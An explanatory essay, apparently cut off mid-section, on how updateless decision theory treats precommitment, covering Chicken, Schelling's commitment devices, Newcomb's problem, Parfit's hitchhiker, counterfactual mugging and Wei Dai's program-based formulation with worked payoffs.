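# Moving logically first: how updateless decision theory treats precommitment and the order of decisions

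## Commitment, prediction and the order of moves

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. Game theory covers cases where the outcome also depends on what other agents choose. People in both fields have long known that an agent can benefit from precommitment, which means binding itself now to a later action it would not otherwise choose. For example, a general may burn the bridge behind his own army to make retreat impossible. An enemy who sees this may withdraw rather than face soldiers who have to fight.

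Precommitment normally requires a device, such as a contract or a burnt bridge, and a chance to use it before the other side has chosen. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations. This could offer much of the same benefit without a device, but only if other parties can predict what the agent would do. They then have reason to treat an agent that would act as if bound like one that really is bound. How far this holds depends on what it means to move first, as does what happens when two agents both rely on it.

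### Payoffs, best responses and Chicken

In game theory, a game is a situation in which at least one agent must anticipate how others will respond in order to do well for itself. Each way the game can end has a payoff for each player, a number that is higher the more the player wants that ending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, payoffs cover everything the player cares about, so they need not represent money or selfish wants. A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff for that player, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

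The game of Chicken illustrates these ideas. Two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road, and each can swerve or go straight. In the table, Row's payoff comes first in each cell and Column's second.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver does best to go straight if the other swerves, getting 4 rather than 3, and to swerve if the other goes straight, getting 1 rather than 0. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomizing, and in each of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 4 instead of 3 by going straight. In a third equilibrium, each driver in effect tosses a fair coin. They then crash one time in four and average 2 each, which is less than the 3 each would get if both swerved.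 The payoffs in the table don't determine which of the three equilibria the drivers will reach.

It matters a good deal whether the players in a game move simultaneously or in sequence. These terms are slightly misleading, because the distinction depends on whether a player knows the other's choice when making its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. One may settle its plan months before the other, but if neither knows what the other has settled, they are playing a simultaneous game, and deciding earlier does not in itself give the first firm an advantage.

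### Throwing out the steering wheel

Herman Kahn, a theorist of nuclear war, described in 1965 how a skilled player might win at Chicken. The driver gets into the car drunk, wearing very dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is up to speed. The Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?* reprints the passage along with Kahn's two conditions, that the other driver must be watching and must not be throwing out his own wheel at the same moment.

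Two cautious drivers, Row and Column, would both have swerved, for 3 each. If Row throws out the steering wheel and Column sees it, Column can either swerve, for 1, or crash, for 0. Column therefore swerves, and Row gets 4 instead of 3 just by giving up an option. *Strategic moves and commitment* explains that there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves, and that throwing out the wheel selects the one that favours the driver who does it.

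Someone choosing alone cannot gain by losing an option, since they could always leave it unused. Here, having the option to swerve did harm because Column could count on its being used. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) put the paradox this way: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling had worked on the Marshall Plan and on foreign aid in Washington, and *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces the idea to negotiations of that kind between allies, rather than to the nuclear stand-off readers now associate with it. An American negotiator with full discretion would end up conceding, because everyone knew he could. If a statute fixed his position, and Congress would not meet again in time to change it, the other government could only accept or reject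 the terms.

Schelling's best-known illustration is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, as the seller knows. The buyer would like to pay $16,000 but cannot credibly refuse to pay $19,000, since he would still come out $1,000 ahead. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would then cost him $24,000, so he would walk away and no longer has to bluff. The forfeit has to be at least $4,000, because with a smaller one he would still buy at some prices above $16,000. The same arithmetic applies to a driver who, instead of discarding the wheel, signs a contract to pay a fine for swerving. Against an opponent who goes straight, swerving is worth 1 and crashing 0, so the fine has to exceed 1. A smaller fine would change neither driver's behaviour and would only reduce his payoff when he swerves.

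Schelling acknowledged that such devices have weaknesses. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, which only shifts the bargaining to the third party. Both sides may also have devices. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by post, where an offer binds the writer on signature but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If their letters cross, each has committed to terms the other can no longer accept, and there is no sale. Being out of reach can therefore be an advantage. If one party is known to be unable to receive messages, news of the other's commitment cannot deter them, so the other does better not to commit.

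Schelling wrote that in bargaining games of this type, the power to commit oneself is equivalent to having the first move. Committing earlier in time is not enough to gain this advantage. In a game of chicken, a driver who threw away his steering wheel an hour ago, out of the other driver's sight, has bound himself but gained nothing, because the other driver is not responding to the commitment.

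### Threats and backward induction

A threat is a commitment about how one will react. Schelling defines it as an assertion that one will do, in some contingency, what one would plainly prefer not to do if the contingency arose. The problem of credibility is whether anyone should believe such an assertion, and the standard test is to reason backward from the end of the game.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, analyzes a market with one established firm and one possible entrant. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent keeps a monopoly profit of 300. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which leaves the entrant 40 and the incumbent 50, or start a price war, which leaves the entrant −10 and the incumbent 0. The incumbent would like to announce that it will start a price war if the entrant comes in. But the incumbent moves last, and after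 entry it gets 50 from sharing and 0 from fighting, so it shares. The entrant can predict this, so it enters and gets 40 rather than 0.

This procedure is backward induction, and it finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every part of it that could be played on its own from some point onwards. The pair "stay out" and "fight if entry occurs" is also a Nash equilibrium, since the incumbent loses nothing by threatening to fight when the entrant stays out. Subgame perfection rules this pair out because the incumbent would not fight once the entrant had entered. Rasmusen adds that if the incumbent could bind itself to fight, the entrant would stay out and the fight would never take place. The threat would then earn the incumbent 250 more than sharing does, at no cost.

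A strategy here is a complete plan, with an action for every point at which the player might have to act, including points that play never reaches. Decision theorists call much the same thing a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Backward induction applies to whole plans, but it tests each part separately, at the moment when the player would have to carry it out.

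It also makes the entrant a modest kind of predictor. A predictor is a party that foresees an agent's choice, by simulation, proof or good evidence, and acts on the forecast. The entrant moves first in time, but it chooses its move by working out what the incumbent will do and responding to that.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published the most famous puzzle about prediction, which he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. The agent knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast this choice, and that the opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box and is empty if it expected the agent to take both.

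| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two leading theories of rational choice both compute an expected utility for each act, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. They differ over which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the act, so the act counts as evidence about the rest of the world. If a predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of $11,000, from a one per cent chance of the million plus the certain thousand. Under EDT, one should therefore take one box, and this holds for any predictor accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

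Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it would cause, given what the agent now knows. Nothing the agent does today can change a forecast made yesterday. If q is the probability that the million is already in the box, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so under CDT the agent should take both. Robert Stalnaker suggested this way of calculating in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978.

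Critics of the causal answer usually object that people who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that the problem is an odd one that rewards irrationality, and that each millionaire would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. They also point to cases in which the evidential answer looks bad. Suppose a medical condition causes both an illness and a taste for some harmless pleasure. Indulging the taste is evidence of the illness but does not cause it, so abstaining to avoid the bad news seems silly. Ellery Eells argued that evidential theory can escape this result, since an agent who already knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about their causes from the act. But the same reasoning would lead her to take both boxes and miss out on the million.

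As a compromise between the camps, a causal theorist can agree that it is rational to prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, since before the forecast that disposition causes the predictor to put the million in. The theorist can still hold that the act of taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. With a nearly perfect predictor, a causal agent who learns of the game before the forecast would pay several hundred thousand dollars for a device that forced her to leave the $1,000 behind. Without the device, she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. She is in the same position as the incumbent that wants to bind itself to fight but cannot.

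### Judging a choice before and after an observation

In Newcomb's problem, the agent need not learn anything between the time when she would like to be bound and the time when she acts. In other problems, the difficulty comes entirely from what she learns in between. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities she holds before she makes some observation. When she updates, she discards the possibilities that the observation has ruled out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. In both CDT and EDT, as philosophers ordinarily state them, the agent updates first and then chooses.

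Rasmusen's two firms can illustrate the effect if we assume that nine entrants in ten can foresee how this particular incumbent would respond, and that the tenth cannot and always enters. Judged by the prior, a policy of fighting every entrant is worth 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 0 = 270 to the incumbent. A policy of sharing is worth 50, because everyone enters. Fighting is the better policy as long as more than one entrant in six can foresee the response.

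When an entrant appears, an incumbent with the fighting policy concludes that it has met the blind one; the probability of this has risen from 10 per cent to certainty. Fighting is now worth 0 and sharing 50. CDT and EDT both favour sharing at this point, because the entrant is already in the market and neither the effects of a price war nor the evidence it would provide can change that. But nine in ten entrants would have foreseen that such an incumbent would share, so it would hardly ever have earned the 300.

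Someone who judges by the updated probabilities can fairly object that the incumbent who fights gives up 50 for profits in a situation it knows it is not in. Someone who judges by the prior can answer that the foresighted entrants respond to the policy, and that a policy of fighting except when someone enters is the same as a policy of sharing. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about which probabilities should govern the choice, those the agent held at the start or those it holds now.

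If others respond to a forecast of an agent's decision, their choices can depend on that decision even though the agent makes it last. This is called moving "logically first", a phrase that goes back to a 2009 discussion of Chicken against an opponent who can predict you. An entrant who foresees the incumbent's later response takes it as given and decides accordingly, much as Column does in Chicken after seeing that Row has thrown the steering wheel onto the road.

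## Parfit's hitchhiker: keeping a promise that nothing enforces

The incumbent in the market game loses its monopoly because the entrant doesn't believe its threat. A promise can fail for the same reason, as in a case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops and offers to take him to town in return for $100 from a cash machine when they get there. The driver can't make him pay once they arrive, but is extremely good at telling from people's faces whether they are lying. Both are entirely selfish. This version comes from *Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The driver in the post is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions.

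### Why the driver leaves him there

A hitchhiker who follows CDT can predict, while still in the desert, that he won't pay. Once he reaches the cash machine he will already be safe, and paying would cost him $100 without causing anything he wants, so he would keep the money. He is therefore lying when he promises to pay, and the driver can see it, so she drives away. They fail to make a deal even though he would gladly have paid far more than $100 for the ride and she would have made the trip for $100.

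Trying to mean what he says doesn't help the hitchhiker, because he would have to form an intention that he already expects to abandon. One reader of Yudkowsky's post compared this to Kavka's toxin, a puzzle about whether anyone can form such an intention.

Like the entrant, the driver acts first in time but responds to a later choice. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats her as a predictor whose forecast takes the hitchhiker's decision procedure as an input. A CDT agent ignores this connection and holds the forecast fixed when it compares paying with not paying, even if the driver has direct access to its decision process.

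EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that it doesn't recommend paying the driver. An evidential agent in town has already updated on being there, so paying would only give him the bad news that he is poorer. If he had to decide while blindfolded, unable to tell whether he was in a car or still lying in the sand, deciding to pay would be excellent news, since the driver usually picks up people who pay.

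Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the case with Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. The structure is the same, with the million in place of the rescue and the $1,000 in place of the fee, yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the descriptions cause the difference, because a death in the desert is vivid and cheating someone who saved your life is shabby. The puzzle concerns a hitchhiker who wouldn't feel more than $100 worth of shame at not paying, since his payoffs should include any shame he would feel, and that much would give him enough reason to pay.

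### How good the driver has to be

Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker and being left behind is worth nothing. Let r be the probability that the driver judges him correctly, whether or not he would pay. If he would pay, she takes him with probability r and he ends up with $999,900. If he wouldn't pay, she takes him only by mistake, with probability 1 − r, and he keeps the full $1,000,000.

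| Driver's accuracy, r | Would pay: r × $999,900 | Would not pay: (1 − r) × $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $499,950 | $500,000 |
| 0.51 | $509,949 | $490,000 |
| 0.60 | $599,940 | $400,000 |
| 0.99 | $989,901 | $10,000 |

The two columns are equal when r is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,999,900, or about 0.500025. The payer does better whenever r is above that value, which is only slightly better than guessing at random. If the driver guesses at random, the cheat does better by $50 on average.

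The driver may also make her two kinds of mistake at different rates. Being a payer is then better as long as she is more than about 1.0001 times as likely to take a payer as a non-payer. If she takes 99 per cent of payers and 98 per cent of non-payers, payers are still $9,901 better off on average.

The driver's predictions can be this inaccurate because the fee is so small compared with the value of the ride. For a ride worth V and a fee of c, her accuracy r has to exceed V ÷ (2V − c) for the hitchhiker to gain from being honest. If the fee were $100 and the ride only saved him a $150 hotel bill, she would need to be right more than three times in four.

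All of these figures compare kinds of people before the driver has judged them. Once the hitchhiker is at the cash machine, he is choosing between $999,900 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he doesn't, however accurate the driver is. He needs some way to make the earlier comparison determine what he does there.

### Contracts, resolutions and dispositions

The obvious solution is a contract. If the hitchhiker could sign an enforceable note to forfeit more than $100 for not paying, he would prefer to pay when he got to town, even if he followed CDT. Leaving the driver a watch that he himself values at more than $100 as a deposit would have the same effect. But he needs to have the watch or a notary with him, and such arrangements usually cost something.

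The philosopher Edward McClennen analyzed that loss in 1985 using a game much like the hitchhiker's. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) reprints the payoffs. Row moves first, and its payoff comes first in each cell. The table describes the moves, which McClennen labeled with letters.

| | Column holds back | Column takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Row trusts** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row protects itself** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

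Column gains 1 by taking advantage, whatever Row has done. Row expects this and protects itself, so they get 2 each, although both would prefer the outcome in which Row trusts and Column holds back. Suppose Column can buy a device that forces it to hold back, which reduces its payoff in that outcome from 3 to 2.8. The purchase is worthwhile, but an agent that could stick to its plan without the device would have kept the other 0.2. McClennen therefore recommended resolute choice, which means adopting the best plan and then carrying it out because one adopted it, without reconsidering at each step. He contrasted this with sophisticated choice, in which an agent treats its later self as someone with different priorities and plans around them, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

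Yudkowsky notes that Ulysses only has to control himself, so a resolution he could keep would do him as much good as a rope, but Column also has to convince Row. If Column privately resolves to hold back and Row protects itself anyway, Column ends up with 1, the worst result it can get. The hitchhiker is in a better position because the driver can read his resolve in his face, and because he only resolves to pay if she takes him. If she doesn't believe him, his resolution leaves him no worse off.

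The philosopher David Gauthier emphasized the sort of person one is. His constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people it expects to keep them too, even when breaking one would benefit it more. In *Bombs and Coconuts*, Parfit (2001) describes the argument as starting from the fact that trustworthy people can enter agreements that exclude the merely prudent. Parfit objected that it would be better to seem trustworthy while being prudent. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this, since they would sometimes fail to hide their intentions.

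The table of driver accuracy shows that Gauthier needs almost no translucency for a life-saving ride, but for the $150 ride the driver must read the hitchhiker's face correctly three times in four. Gauthier's reply is therefore strong for agreements whose benefits far outweigh the burden of keeping them, and weak for ordinary bargains with strangers.

Gauthier then claimed that, since it is in our interests to be trustworthy, it is rational to act on that disposition when the time comes. A causal theorist can accept everything before this claim. *Can you control the past?* gives the usual reply that it can be rational to turn yourself into almost anything if someone pays you enough. In an example from Yudkowsky, a superintelligent being threatens to kill a woman's daughter unless she chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, and it can monitor her thoughts to check that she does. If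 she can alter her own mind to choose this way, she should, but this doesn't make alphabetical order a sensible basis for decisions.

Yudkowsky argues that Newcomb's problem differs from the alphabetical boxes because the predictor cares only about what the agent will do, while the being with the boxes cares about how the woman reaches her decision. The hitchhiker's driver is like the predictor, since she will take anyone who is going to pay, whatever his reasons. This is a good answer to the complaint that such cases reward irrationality as such, but it doesn't address the causal theorist's other complaint, that the driver has already made her decision by the time the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine.

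The two sides disagree about what resolving early to pay adds. If the driver can foresee a spontaneous payment as well as a planned one, a hitchhiker who decides to pay only after reaching town does as well as one who decided in the desert. Writing about Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky says that an agent with no reason to decide early should not need to bind itself, and he takes such a need as a sign that its way of deciding is flawed. The causal theorist answers that an early resolution causes the good outcome, while a late decision is only correlated with it.

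### Rewriting oneself at seven o'clock

The most thorough remedy is for the agent to change how it makes decisions. Suppose it is a program that can alter its own code, and that drivers predict its behaviour by reading that code. At 7:00 it is running CDT and expects to need a lift later. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post in which Wei Dai proposed UDT, Yudkowsky worked out what such an agent would do.

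An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can rewrite itself would switch to something like Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). A TDT agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision computation wherever that computation occurs, including inside a predictor's forecast. A driver who reads the rewritten code at 7:05 will see that the agent will pay, and will stop. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes the rescue.

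Now suppose another driver read the code at 6:59 and has already decided whether to come. Nothing the agent does at 7:00 can cause her to change her decision. If she is coming, refusing to pay her will save the agent $100, and if she isn't, refusing costs nothing. So the agent rewrites itself to pay only drivers who saw its code after 7:00. But the 6:59 driver is just as good a forecaster and could predict this exception, so she stays at home. If both drivers are infallible and each is equally likely to be the one the agent needs, the exception reduces its expected payoff from $999,900 to $499,950.

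Even if a causal agent foresees this, it can't leave the exception out while still following CDT, because it would have to treat a forecast made at 6:59 as depending on what it does at 7:00.

The boundary looks arbitrary because the two drivers are equally accurate, charge the same fee, and want to know the same thing. It falls at 7:00 only because the agent happened to rewrite itself then. If the agent had done so at 6:50, it would pay both drivers. Yudkowsky thought that inventing a new decision theory would be wasted effort if the inventor still took both boxes against a predictor that had read them perfectly but five seconds too early.

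A causal theorist can say that the line separates forecasts the rewrite can affect from those it can't, and that the clock time is only a proxy for this. A driver who arrives at 7:05 with a copy of the code from 6:59 therefore counts as an early reader. This explains why CDT draws the line where it does, but the agent still does worse with early readers than it would have done without the exception. Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT tells agents to abandon it for future problems but keep it for those already under way. They report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this result and hold that it is rational to be inconsistent over time in this way.

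While discussing a different game, Dai raised the practical difficulty that a rewrite is useful only if others can detect it. A driver who can read neither code nor faces can't tell whether the agent has become one that pays. If she stops for it anyway, the only effect of the rewrite is that the agent pays her $100.

### Does being unable to bind oneself excuse the theory?

If none of these remedies is available and the hitchhiker dies, a defender of CDT can blame the circumstances. The hitchhiker was unable to bind himself in the desert, and if he had been able to, doing so would have been the rational choice under CDT.

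*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003; published in *Mind* in 2004) defends standard decision theory in this way against different puzzles. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10.

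Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, accepting this one makes her slightly better off, because one piece never changes whether the total is infinite. So she accepts every piece and ends up with −9, as she knew she would. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in the garden. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that her reasoning is not at fault, and that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind".

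In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) states the idea behind this as the Binding Principle, which says that if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results don't count against it. He inferred the wording from their discussion, and one of the three confirmed that it matched his own view. Meacham then argues that the principle is false. Giving an agent the power to bind itself adds options, which changes the problem. Saying that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself is just saying that she would have been fine in a different situation. Likewise, the fact that an omniscient agent wouldn't have needed a theory's bad advice doesn't excuse the theory for giving it.

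He supports this with a parallel to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which a man must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has almost certainly foreseen his choice and will be waiting there. Under CDT, as soon as the man leans towards one city, he has reason to prefer the other. Some causal theorists reply that he should toss a coin, which would give him an even chance of survival. Meacham objects that this works only if Death can't predict the coin, which changes the puzzle. Wolfgang Schwarz accepts the parallel but draws the opposite lesson. He has argued that ideally rational agents do need a capacity to randomize, and he is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that they also need a capacity to bind themselves. That may be right about ideal agents, but it doesn't help a hitchhiker who lacks that capacity decide what to do.

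There is a more modest version of the defence, which Meacham accepts. If no rule could avoid a bad result without binding, then no rule should take the blame for it. But he thinks there are rules that do avoid it, and he constructs one. It ranks complete strategies, where a strategy S assigns acts to every decision problem the agent might face, by their committal expected utility:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

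The sum runs over all the ways w that the world might be. The term iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave to w, and ic(w : S) is its initial credence, or degree of belief, in w on the supposition that it follows S. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act that strategy assigns to its present situation. Unlike in Gauthier's and McClennen's proposals, it need not have made a plan or resolution beforehand. The agent still uses what it has learned, because a strategy can assign different acts to different states of knowledge. But what it has learned doesn't affect how it ranks the strategies, and UDT also chooses by the prior.

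For the hitchhiker with a 99 per cent accurate driver, the strategy of paying on arrival has an expected value of $989,901 and that of keeping the money $10,000, so he pays. This calculation assumes that supposing he follows a strategy changes the probability that the driver takes him. The colon in the formula is a placeholder that evidential and causal theorists fill in differently. On the evidential reading, the supposition changes the driver's forecast. On a causal reading that holds the forecast fixed, paying loses $100 in every case in which she takes him, even by his initial credences. Going back to an earlier standpoint therefore leads him to pay only if he also regards the driver's choice as depending on his strategy.

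The same point shows that the defence from binding is incomplete. Meacham describes a predictor who fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem before the agent is born. A causal agent with unlimited power to bind itself still takes both boxes, because nothing it does can affect a prediction made before it existed. A driver who had chosen her route by such a prediction would likewise leave the agent in the desert, however many contracts it could sign. An inability to bind itself can't explain the agent's failure in that case.

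Meacham's argument also has limits. It removes an excuse for the hitchhiker's refusal to pay, but a causal theorist who never found that refusal counterintuitive doesn't need an excuse. Meacham himself says that these results are demerits to weigh against others, and that his own rule has demerits too. For example, it tells an alcoholic who likes the company in a bar to go there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if he is nearly certain that he will drink once inside.

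Some people ask why an agent should care what looked best by credences it no longer holds. Meacham replies that the question assumes the standard theory if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by one's current credences. His reply is fair, but he still has to say which credences are the initial ones. He suggests that they might be the first the agent ever had, or those it ought to have if it had no evidence at all. The choice makes no difference for most hitchhikers, but it matters for one whose first experience is of waking up in town, in the driver's car, already knowing how he got there. He was never uncertain about the rescue, so he should keep the $100 by his first credences, but pay by the credences he ought to have without any evidence. If he goes by his first credences, his decision depends on a boundary at the moment he woke up, which is as hard to justify as the one at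 seven o'clock.

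## Counterfactual mugging: choosing a policy before the coin lands

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the agent gets nothing for her money and knows it when she pays, unlike the hitchhiker, who pays $100 in town after getting his ride. Omega, an honest being that predicts people extremely well, tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which came up heads. Omega had decided before the toss that on heads it would ask her for $100. On tails it would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would have paid on heads. She knew nothing of this before the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

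In Nesov's version, Omega asks for money on tails and gives the reward on heads. Wei Dai swapped the sides when he turned the case into a short program in August 2009. One of Nesov's readers pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already reported much the same puzzle in 2007, attributing it to someone named Korff.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Omega explains the deal only after the coin has landed. If the agent had known about it in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused, which would have made paying Omega cheaper than refusing.

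A hitchhiker who pays the driver in town has already benefited, because she saved his life by taking him there, but nobody who pays Omega has gained anything. Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each start with $100, Omega predicts all of them correctly, and half of each group see heads. The 500 payers who see heads end up with nothing, while the 500 refusers who see heads keep their $100. The payers do better as a group only because the 500 who saw tails have $10,100 each.

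### Why timeless decision theory gave no answer

A TDT agent doesn't pay, even though it treats a predictor's forecast as depending on its decision. Yudkowsky's outline of the theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), shows why. The agent uses its observations to fill in the background facts, then sets each possible output in turn and recalculates everything that depends on it.

This is enough for the hitchhiker. The driver's forecast depends on his decision computation, and his being in town depends on her forecast. So when he considers refusing, he has to recalculate where he would be, and he concludes that he would still be in the desert. But a coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's decision. When Nesov's agent considers refusing, the coin is still heads. Omega's forecast would change, but Omega doesn't use it on heads, so the only difference between paying and refusing is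 the $100.

Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory* lists the case, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, among the problems he couldn't solve. He thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning that an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite itself to pay. But he had no general rule that produced this answer. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, then act on that decision even though he did know, but he couldn't formalize how a decision in one state of knowledge should determine a decision in another.

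Telling the agent to forget the coin would not work, because if a bookmaker offers her a bet on the toss she has just seen, she should use what she saw. She needs a rule that lets her take heads into account when she bets but still has her pay Omega.

### Dai's first version

Dai proposed one a few weeks later. *Towards a New Decision Theory* puts the reader in the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to an input, X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. Its output, Y, is its decision. To compare Y with an alternative, Z, it works out what would be different if S, given X, returned Y rather than Z.

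Choosing Y most directly affects any program that calls S with the input X, since that program will receive Y. The choice also determines the output of related routines in other programs, such as a routine that shares none of S's code but always gives the same output as S, or one that gives only the first bit of S's output. Dai then treats the physical universe as a program of this kind, a world program, which calls S wherever the agent makes a decision. A predictor that reads S is another part of the same program.

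The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it works with a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. An execution history is a complete record of how one of them runs, and E stands for a list of such histories, one for each program. The agent's utility function, U, assigns a value to every such list. To estimate how the programs would run, the agent has what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that supplies probabilities for facts the agent can't work out exactly. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X. The value of an output is then

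EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over every possible E. The algorithm returns the Y with the highest total.

Dai didn't say how the mathematical intuition works, and he regarded maximizing expected utility under mathematical uncertainty as a temporary placeholder. He also had no method for translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

The formula has no updating step. The input X determines which of its outputs the agent is setting, but it doesn't reduce the probability of any world program. If a program never calls S with input X and contains nothing else that depends on S's answer to X, it runs the same way whatever Y is. It therefore adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the comparison. The agent can ignore that program without setting its probability to zero and rescaling the rest.

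*Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes the change as a small edit to evidential decision theory. In the first version of UDT, later called UDT 1.0, the agent conditions only on its act and no longer on its observations.

### The sum for Omega's coin

Dai's world program for counterfactual mugging starts with a balance of 100. On heads, it calls the agent, S, with the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if the answer is to pay. On tails, it runs Omega's forecaster on S, again with the input "heads", and adds 10,000 if the forecaster predicts that S would pay. The agent's answer to "heads" therefore affects the balance whichever way the coin lands.

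| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays on heads** | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| **Refuses on heads** | $100 | $100 | $100 |

These averages assume a perfect forecaster, but paying can still be better when Omega is much less accurate. Let a be the probability that Omega forecasts payment if the agent would pay, and b the probability that it does so if the agent would refuse. A payer averages 50 + 5,000a dollars and a refuser 100 + 5,000b. Paying is better when a − b is greater than 0.01, which means that it only has to raise the chance of a forecast of payment by more than one percentage point. If Omega forecasts payment for 52 per cent of payers and 50 per cent of refusers, payers average $2,650 and refusers $2,600.

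The coin needn't be fair either. With a perfect forecaster, paying still has a higher expected value than refusing when the chance of heads is 99 per cent, but only by $1, because the expected loss from heads is $99 and the expected gain from tails is $100.

Dai also assumes that utility equals the balance in dollars, which matters more. If the agent's utility were the logarithm of her balance, giving up her last $100 would be infinitely bad, and she would refuse under the same theory. UDT specifies which probabilities the agent should use, not whether she should pay Omega. With Dai's numbers, those probabilities favour paying.

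### Learning without updating

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, despite its name, and Dai included an example to show this. Five red and five white balls come out of an urn one at a time, and before each draw the agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. Saying 0.5 scores −1 whichever colour appears, and a confident correct answer scores close to 0.

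Here the input is the list of colours drawn so far. The prior treats all 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten balls as equally likely. Suppose the first ball is red. The agent's answer to the input "red" affects its score only in the 1,814,400 orders that begin with a red ball, because it never receives that input in the others. The second ball is also red in 806,400 of those orders, so the answer with the best average score is 806,400 ÷ 1,814,400, or 4/9. An ordinary Bayesian reaches the same figure by noting that four of the nine remaining balls are red.

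An agent that continues this way finishes with a score of about −7.98 in every order. An agent that ignored its observations and always said 0.5 would finish with −10.

In the urn example, orders that begin with white don't affect the comparison, because nothing in them depends on what the agent says after seeing red. Tails does affect the comparison in Omega's coin toss, because what happens on tails depends on Omega's forecast of what the agent does after seeing heads. The bookmaker's bet is like the urn because it involves no predictor. The agent's reply to a bet offered after heads affects only what happens on heads, so she bets on heads.

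### Two copies that must differ

In February 2010, Dai described a problem that UDT 1.0 can get wrong. Omega copies the agent and gives each copy a number, 1 or 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

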